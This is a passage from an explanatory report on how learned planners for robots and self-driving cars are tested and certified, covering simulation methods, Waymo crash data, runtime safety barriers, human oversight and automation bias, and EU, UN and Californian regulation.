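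The University of Michigan group behind that work later developed an independent safety assessment that combines a set of fixed scenarios with a drive through realistic traffic. In that assessment, Autoware.Universe crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, as described earlier. At that rate, plain sampling would need only about 33,000 simulated miles to reach a 10% error. It would need roughly 1,000 times as many for software that crashed as rarely as people do, so the faster methods are most useful for the safest planners.

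### Errors that faster tests inherit

Importance sampling, adaptive stress testing and Feng's method all depend on a simulator and on assumptions about how often each situation occurs. If a simulated floor has too much grip, importance sampling will underestimate the failure rate, and a stress test may miss a collision. Engineers therefore need to validate the simulator before they use it to speed up testing.

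Mistakes about frequency are harder to notice because the simulated collisions look realistic. Suppose the engineers assume that a bed rolls out once in 1,000 deliveries, but it happens once in 100. Every weight that includes a bed will be ten times too small, and the engineers will estimate one failure in a million when the true rate is ten in a million. A stress test with the same mistake could rank the bed below a less likely hazard.

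Feng and colleagues based their simulated traffic on recordings of real driving, in which near-collisions are scarce, so their assumptions about how often situations occur are least certain for the situations that matter most. Testing a real car removes errors in simulating how that car steers and brakes, but the traffic around it is still simulated.

### Why open-loop scores can mislead

Developers of driving planners often test on recordings instead of in simulation. In an open-loop test, the planner is given a recorded scene and proposes a path, which the developers score by how close it is to the path the human driver took. The recording continues the same way whatever the planner proposes, so the test does not show what the planner's mistakes would lead to.

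A planner that always steers one degree too far left can still get a good open-loop score, because over the next 10 metres its path is only 17 centimetres from the human driver's. The next recorded scene then starts with the car back in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the car would be 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres if the planner never corrected the error. An open-loop score can also penalise good driving, for example when the planner waits behind a cyclist whom the human driver overtook.

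The best-known evidence comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,000 hours of human driving in four cities. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Daniel Dauner, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues compared planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests, each scored out of 100. One simple learned planner received only the centre line of its lane and the car's own recent movements. It had no information about other traffic, yet it got the best open-loop score, 86. In the closed-loop tests, where its choices moved the simulated car, it scored between 50 and 54. A planner based on hand-written rules scored 42 in the open-loop test and over 90 in the closed-loop tests.

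Even a high closed-loop score on nuPlan doesn't show that a planner can handle rare situations, because most nuPlan scenes are routine. In 2024, Hallgarten and colleagues added rare and difficult situations to nuPlan to create a harder closed-loop benchmark, interPlan. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could handle these situations safely.

Closed-loop simulation also takes a lot of computation for planners that use camera images, because the simulator has to render a new view after every move. Wei Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Before the test, they generate images of each recorded scene from many nearby positions, angles and speeds. They also score the planner on these images, giving more weight to the positions closest to where its own path would have taken it. This tests whether a planner that drifts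 left can recover.

Pseudo-simulation scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method, so pseudo-simulation is a good way to discard weak planners with little computation. But the closed-loop results also came from a simulator, so the 80% figure does not measure how well the scores predict crashes on the road.

### What driverless fleets have shown

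The newest road data come from Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compared its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, excluding freeways.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
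|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is standard for rare events, and that the human rate is known exactly. They account for chance variation but not for any bias in the comparison.

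Waymo did this analysis itself, although it used a method from peer-reviewed papers and published the underlying data. The main independent check is the IIHS study described earlier, which covered about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a 95% range of 60% to 75% for the reduction in crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 68% to 89% for crashes with nonfatal injuries. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

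The two analyses use very different human benchmarks. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. IIHS does neither. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Across all cities, Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 and the IIHS figure is 1.49.

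Comparing Waymo's current injury rate, 0.67, with the lower IIHS benchmark gives a reduction of 55% instead of 82%. This understates the reduction, because Waymo counts every alleged injury and drives more in dense areas. Still, it suggests that the size of the benefit depends much more on the choice of benchmark than on chance, and that there is a benefit with either benchmark.

Some critics also argue that comparing Waymos with ordinary cars, many of them old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's results by type of crash are evidence against this. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, but Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at intersections, where it had 15 crashes and human drivers would have had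 404. In front-to-rear crashes, which include those where someone else ran into the Waymo, the reduction was only 48%.

Empty cars also improve the injury figures, because they have no passengers to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their driverless crashes had nobody inside. This probably explains only part of the difference, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

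### Whether the data can speak to deaths

Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. *Data* describes another crash, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and was hit and killed by another car. The Waymos may have done nothing wrong, but a fair count has to include both crashes because the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers.

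With at least two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is at least 6.3/271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is about twice Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09, so the data don't show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths. The IIHS benchmark is easier to beat because it counts every driver involved in a fatal crash on city streets, but Waymo's upper bound is still slightly above that rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles. With only one fatal crash, the upper bound would have been 1.7, and Waymo would have beaten the IIHS benchmark with 95% confidence.

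A conclusion is too weak to rely on if one crash can reverse it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and it combines them with serious injuries. The IIHS study recorded no deaths in 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crash involvements over that distance, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when replacing the driver who started it, and 82% when replacing the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developer's own simulations, and replaying past crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

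### After a software update or in a new city

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, so they reflect the company's record better than the current version's performance. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few for each.

Waymo's pooled record has been fairly steady. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts the earlier reduction in injury crashes at 79% after 56.7 million miles, compared with 82% now. This is evidence that Waymo's process for approving updates works, and an operator can reasonably count it when judging the next update. That update could still be faulty, and the fault would reach every car that installed it.

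A bad update would show up sooner in data on common crashes than in data on rare ones. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the company's last two reports. At the fleet's usual rates, that distance would produce an average of about 34 injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones. If an update doubled both rates, the increase to 67 injury crashes would stand out. The average for serious crashes would rise to only 1.1, with a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

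Developers therefore have to find most faults before release. They can run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenes, repeat every past failure, and install the update on a few cars first. Some statisticians also discount old evidence instead of discarding it. If the hospital's engineers think each clean delivery with the old planner is worth a tenth of one with the new planner, they can count 30,000 old deliveries as 3,000, which gives a bound of one failure in 1,000. The tenth is a judgement, which the engineers should base on what the update changed. They might keep most of the evidence if the update added a new route to the pharmacy, but very little if it retrained a neural network.

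A planner deployed in a new city runs the same software in different conditions. IIHS found that Waymo crashed slightly more often than human drivers in Austin, but the finding was based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. That is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 3.5. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

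In Atlanta, where Waymo is at an earlier stage, its cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had 56, which is strong evidence of a benefit. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and 15% of the time they would have had none by chance alone.

Evidence from one place applies best to another when both have the same hazards. People run red lights in every city, so thousands of encounters with red-light runners in Phoenix help predict how the cars would handle them in Atlanta. None of Waymo's five areas has much snow, so the 271.3 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence of how the cars would handle a blizzard in Minneapolis.

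## Does a human or safety device in between justify lighter testing?

A simple, well-tested device that can override a planner's commands often justifies lighter testing of the planner. Engineers then have to test the device about as strictly as they would have tested the planner, and show that the same cause will not make both fail. People can serve the same purpose, but they are far less reliable when they have only seconds to notice a rare mistake.

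### One cycle of a safety check

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a sorting program that is fast but too complicated to verify. Engineers pair it with a slow program that they have proved correct. A small checker stops the fast program from adding or deleting items and confirms that its output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

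Nobody can check whether a wheel speed is "correct" in this way, but a device can check whether the robot would still be able to stop. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a formula for a warehouse robot:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay between sensing and braking, and a is the deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 20 centimetres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. One cycle then goes like this:

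1. **Sense.** A scanner measures the clear distance ahead. After subtracting the possible measurement error, the device counts on 0.8 metres.
2. **Propose.** The planner asks to continue at 1.2 metres per second.
3. **Check.** The device compares the 0.95 metres needed with the 0.8 available.
4. **Permit or brake.** The device rejects the command and brakes. With 2 metres clear, it would have let the command through.

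The device also has to account for what could happen before its next check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safe controller then took over. If the device checks ten times a second, the robot covers 12 centimetres between checks. It therefore needs at least 1.07 metres of clear floor before the device can safely let it continue at this speed.

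### From Simplex to an aircraft standard

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, a name that dates from 1998. It has a complex controller that does the work, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe; as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it does not have to do the complex one's job.

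Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary software is based on control laws from the older 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle. A fallback can be as simple as one predefined manoeuvre. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the automatic system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground rolls the aircraft and then pulls up. This system protects against a human pilot's mistakes.

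The safety device reduces performance because the complex controller is allowed to operate only in states from which the fallback can recover. If engineers can prove recovery for only a few states, the device will intervene even when there is no danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this for mobile robots by adjusting the safe region to the context and switching between several fallbacks. In their tests, the system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also shielded a controller that had learned by imitation.

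*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the safety of the fallback controller during operation, so the controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. The paper proves that the method prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The proof applies to real aircraft only if the model of their motion is accurate enough, so using this kind of safety device still requires validating a simulator.

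Aircraft makers have a standard for such barriers, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, applies to any function that nobody has developed to normal aviation standards, including machine learning. It requires designers to work out where the barrier provides protection:

protected conditions = (conditions where a monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (conditions where a recovery function can keep the system safe)

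The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must be met. If the hospital robot's scanner can't detect glass doors and its brakes can't hold it on a ramp, the barrier protects people only on level floors in areas without glass doors. The designer has to confine the system to those conditions.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains that the barrier needs the same level of assurance as the function it guards. If a planner's failure could cause a catastrophe, its barrier has to meet the strictest level. A barrier still helps because it can be small enough to pass, and because the manufacturer can keep improving the planner with less recertification. The hospital could install a retrained planner every month without changing the scanner circuit. ASTM adds that designers should not use a barrier to make up for a badly designed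 planner.

### How ISO 26262 splits a requirement

Carmakers can claim credit for a barrier by splitting a safety requirement between two independent parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011) allows these splits, where QM stands for ordinary quality management:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |

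If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the parts of every split in the table add up to the original level. The numbers are only a memory aid, but they show that a split redistributes the rigour without removing it.

For a learned planner, the most useful split is D + QM, in which the barrier meets level D and the planner needs only ordinary quality management (QM). This avoids requiring code analysis that reveals little about a neural network. But each part has to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the barrier must be able to prevent the accident whatever the planner does. The component that switches between the planner and the barrier generally keeps the original level.

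If the two parts aren't independent enough, both keep the original level. Two copies of the same software generally aren't, because a bug in one is also in the other. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes using three or more learned components with different models, training data and development teams. This makes shared faults less likely, but the components could still have the same weakness if every team collected its images on sunny days.

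The current edition of Part 9, from 2018, keeps this method. ISO is revising it, and a comment period on a working draft closed in March 2026.

### Four conditions for credit

A barrier deserves credit only for hazards where it meets four conditions.

To justify lighter testing, the human or safety device in between has to sense the danger independently. In an example from Or, a robot's map is out of date and does not show an obstacle in the aisle. The planner proposes a shortcut, and a content filter passes it because moving to a pallet is not malicious. The motor controller also accepts the command because it relies on the same map, so none of the three layers stops the collision. A scanner that does not rely on the map could have prevented it. Canadian nuclear regulators go further and require safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, according to *Separating Safety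 and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

The barrier also has to cover the hazard. A scanner mounted 20 centimetres above the floor may detect a bed's wheels but miss a tray table that sticks out at waist height.

The safety device also has to act in time, and engineers have to count all the time from the first sensor reading to the end of the stop. In Or's example, if a wet floor halves the deceleration, the distance needed to stop rises from 0.95 to 1.4 metres, and a device set for a dry floor will brake too late. The device and the planner could both make this mistake if the device's designers took the dry-floor figure from the planner's simulator.

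Finally, the system needs a safe state to go to. A delivery robot can usually stop. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle becomes safe when a faulty function switches off, which is not true of an automated car. A car that shuts down in the fast lane is still in danger, so it needs a backup that can steer it to the side of the road.

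### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the barrier misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 an hour

or once in 10 million hours. Now suppose 5% of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also blinds the barrier, such as a power dip that freezes the camera and the scanner together. The barrier misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest:

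0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000051 an hour

That is about 51 times the independent rate.

| Share of dangerous commands that also blind the barrier | Misses among the rest | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million hours |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 196,000 hours |
| 5% | 1 in 1 million | 200,000 hours |
| 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 million hours |

Making the barrier a thousand times better at its ordinary job barely helps. Giving the scanner its own battery might help a great deal.

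Barriers are attractive because they reduce the testing needed. Without one, engineers would need about 30 million accident-free hours to demonstrate a rate of one accident in 10 million hours. With an independent barrier, they need roughly 30,000 hours without a dangerous command from the planner, plus 3,000 staged obstacles, all caught by the barrier. A few robots could complete both tests within a year.

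Independence is much harder to demonstrate by testing. To show that fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000 occurs while the barrier is blinded, the engineers would have to observe about 3,000 genuine dangerous commands. If one occurs every 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of testing, which is what they hoped to avoid. Staged obstacles do not help, because they do not result from a planner fault and so cannot show whether such a fault also blinds the barrier. The engineers instead have to trace every shared cable, sensor, map and assumption, and then cause faults on purpose to see what else fails.

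### People who trust the machine too much

A person can also be the barrier. F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function, and the appendix to MIL-STD-882E counts a human action the same as a device. Experiments on automated advice give reason to doubt that a human action and a device are equivalent.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them were accurate.

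If the hospital's attendant missed 41% of the planner's dangerous commands, as those students did with events the aid failed to flag, an accident would happen about every 24,000 hours, compared with every 10 million hours with the independent device. The laboratory figure may not apply to a hospital. An attendant might do better than the students, who were not professionals, or worse, because the attendant would see failures far less often and rarer failures are usually harder to catch.

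Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main test. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were not a dependable check.

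The effect is smaller in some settings. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, *Automation bias*, pooled studies of clinical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. An aid that is usually right may still prevent more errors than it causes. That is a good reason to give it to a doctor, but it doesn't mean the doctor will reliably catch the aid's mistakes.

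### How long people take to take over

Someone who supervises a moving machine also needs time to regain control of it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour in non-urgent conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7.

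People respond faster in emergencies. Bo Zhang and colleagues, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), combined results from 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Engineers shouldn't design for the average, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. A driver can also have a hand on the wheel without having understood the situation.

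Trent Victor and colleagues tested human supervision on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for about 30 minutes, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Many had come to expect the car to avoid it, and a camera that checks where a supervisor is looking would not have detected that expectation.

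### The Uber test-vehicle death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's sensors detected her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier movements with each change, so it could not predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
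- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel. She had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and had looked up about a second earlier.

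The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed its risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

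Volvo had also built an independent barrier into the car, automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes worked, but the simulations suggest that a simple device would have been a much better barrier than one person asked to watch the road hour after hour.

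Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate for the same reason. If a barrier interrupts too often, someone is likely to weaken it or switch it off. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking active and went back to two operators.

### When human oversight works

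People do better when they have time, information and the authority to act. Even two extra seconds can help. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds reacted sooner but made poorer decisions, checking their mirrors less and braking more.

A hospital study gives stronger evidence, although it tested a check on doctors rather than on a machine. In *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (1999), Lucian Leape and colleagues had a senior pharmacist join doctors while they decided on treatment. Preventable harm from prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days, while a comparison unit showed no such fall. The pharmacist could see each patient's records and raise a problem before anyone gave a dose.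 Doctors accepted 362 of the 366 recommendations, so in practice the pharmacist had authority. The pharmacist worked in one unit of one hospital, and a reviewer with less expertise or standing might have achieved little.

A robot's designers can provide some of the same advantages by having the robot stop before it asks for help. If the hospital robot meets a bed it can't classify, it can brake and send a picture to an attendant, who can take 25 seconds to answer without putting anybody at risk. This does not work for a car in the fast lane or a drone low on battery, where waiting is itself dangerous. The attendant may also start approving every request without looking, so the hospital should occasionally send pictures that contain a known danger and count how many the attendant catches.

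### Hazards that no simple limit captures

The robot could drive perfectly and still hand a nurse the wrong medicine. The scanner and brakes would not intervene, because the robot kept its distance and stayed within its speed limit. The danger depends on which medicine it delivered and who will take it.

Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The hospital cannot verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, for example by limiting the size of each dose and enforcing a minimum time between doses. But if someone loads a cartridge ten times as strong as the pump is set for, the same limits allow ten times as much drug.

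Engineers can sometimes reduce the check for such a hazard to a simple comparison. Many hospitals have a nurse scan the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer checks both against the prescription. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), Eric Poon and colleagues observed more than 14,000 doses in one hospital. Errors other than wrong timing affected 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, a fall of 41%. That is a large benefit, but it falls far short of a barrier that misses only one error in 1,000.

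Part of the reason is that nurses work around the barcode check. Ross Koppel and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), found that nurses overrode alerts for about 10% of the medications they recorded. Koppel's team identified 31 causes of workarounds, including unreadable codes and dead batteries. The check also works only if the label matches the contents and the prescription is right. If the pharmacy puts the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled packet, the planner and the barcode check will make the same mistake, because both rely on the label. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the codes will still match.

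The hospital therefore has to decide for each hazard separately how much a safeguard reduces the testing needed. The laser scanner may justify fewer full-speed collision trials for the planner, but it doesn't justify testing less often whether the robot picks the right packet.

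## What do laws and certifiers require today?

Few laws grade AI systems by their closeness to physical action. Regulators look instead at what the maker intends a system to do, how badly a failure could hurt someone, how much of the task a person still does, or whether a professional can check the system's advice. As of December 2026, they mostly apply older product rules, because many of the rules written for AI in physical products are still drafts or don't start to apply until 2027 or 2028.

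### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for high-risk systems. AI in a physical product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses of AI, such as serving as a safety component in the management of road traffic or the water supply.

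The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the first condition and has been in force since 27 July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or automation does not count.

The hospital robot's planner is a safety component under the second test because its failure could drive 200 kilograms into a patient, even though its purpose, delivering medicines, sounds like automation. If a laser scanner can stop the robot whatever the planner does, the manufacturer might argue that a planner failure no longer endangers anyone. The definition doesn't specify whether to judge the failure with or without the scanner. If the argument succeeded, the planner would no longer be in the high-risk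 class, but under MIL-STD-882E it would stay at index 1.

Whether a system is classed as high-risk matters a lot, because the Act does not divide that class into grades. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training and test data, and keep technical documentation and logs. The system must allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify a number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

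The assessor is either the manufacturer or a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, provided they also follow harmonised standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

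Those standards are late, which is one reason EU lawmakers postponed the duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products. As of December 2026, no manufacturer has to meet them.

### Machinery from January 2027

The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where the Act's technical requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not have to assess the AI component and the complete machine separately.

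The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the automation company Pilz (2023), so the old directive still governs a robot sold in December 2026.

The new regulation requires a third-party assessment for six categories of machinery. These categories, listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, include vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools, and safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

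Nobody has defined that phrase. As the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, it could mean only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also the far more common systems that learn during development and then stay fixed. Suppose the hospital robot used a neural network to detect people and brake for them. An outside body would have to examine that network under the broad reading, but under the narrow one the manufacturer could freeze the network before sale and do the assessment itself. The choice of reading also affects which systems fall under the AI requirements due in 2028, because these cover only systems that meet both of the AI Act's conditions, one of which is third-party assessment.

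Until then, the Machinery Regulation itself requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and space, and that people can correct them at any time. Manufacturers also have to assess the risks of every machine. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to follow current technical standards and the state of science while they wait for harmonised standards.

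### Automated driving at the UN, in the EU and in the United States

The first global regulation on driverless vehicles has passed a UN vote but is not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for it on 24 June 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will become UN Regulation No. 185 and take effect at the end of January 2027.

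Manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout a vehicle's life. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must also use credible methods such as simulation, track tests and road tests. National authorities will grant approvals. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

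The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a national authority approves each vehicle type, but each country still decides where such vehicles may operate. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management system and safety analysis, checks the credibility of any simulations used as evidence, and has the vehicle tested.

The United States has no federal approval step for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A vehicle without conventional controls may need an exemption, and the law has long limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

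States decide who may test and operate driverless vehicles on their roads. California's rules have three stages, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy the vehicles commercially. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must also prepare a safety case. The DMV adopted these rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. The emergency-response provisions apply from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

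### One shuttle under EU and Californian rules

Suppose a company builds an electric shuttle with eight seats, no steering wheel and a learned planner. It will run at up to 25 miles per hour on a fixed route between a railway station and a hospital.

| | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle itself | Type approval by a national authority | Self-certification to federal standards, with an exemption if the missing controls require one |
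| Main documents | Description of the driving system and operating domain, hazard analysis, safety management system, operating instructions | Safety case, operating domain, plan for working with police and firefighters |
| Tests | Track and road scenarios run by or for the authority; validated simulations | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without |
| Who approves the driving | The national type-approval authority | The DMV, at each stage |
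| Permission for the service | National or local authorities | The state's Public Utilities Commission, for a commercial passenger service |
| After launch | Reports of safety-related events to the authority | Reports of collisions, mileage, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking |

The AI Act adds no direct requirements to the EU column, because road vehicles are also in Section B. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

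California's mileage requirement depends on speed as well as weight. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage. The usual federal definition requires a loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. Eight adults weigh about 1,300 pounds, so the shuttle would probably be too heavy to qualify.

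Five shuttles averaging 10 miles per hour for 12 hours a day would complete each 50,000-mile stage in 83 days. A safety driver may prevent crashes in the first stage, so only the second shows how the shuttle performs without one. If the shuttles complete 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on their crash rate is 60 per million miles (3/50,000), about 15 times the human rate in the insurance institute's study of Waymo. The mileage can expose common faults before the public rides, but it cannot show that the shuttle is as safe as a human driver.

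The EU regulation gives a much more ambitious rate, one death in 10 million hours of operation, as an example of an acceptable risk. To demonstrate that rate only by driving, 100 shuttles would have to run 16 hours a day for about 51 years without a death. The rate is only indicative, and a manufacturer can propose another measure.

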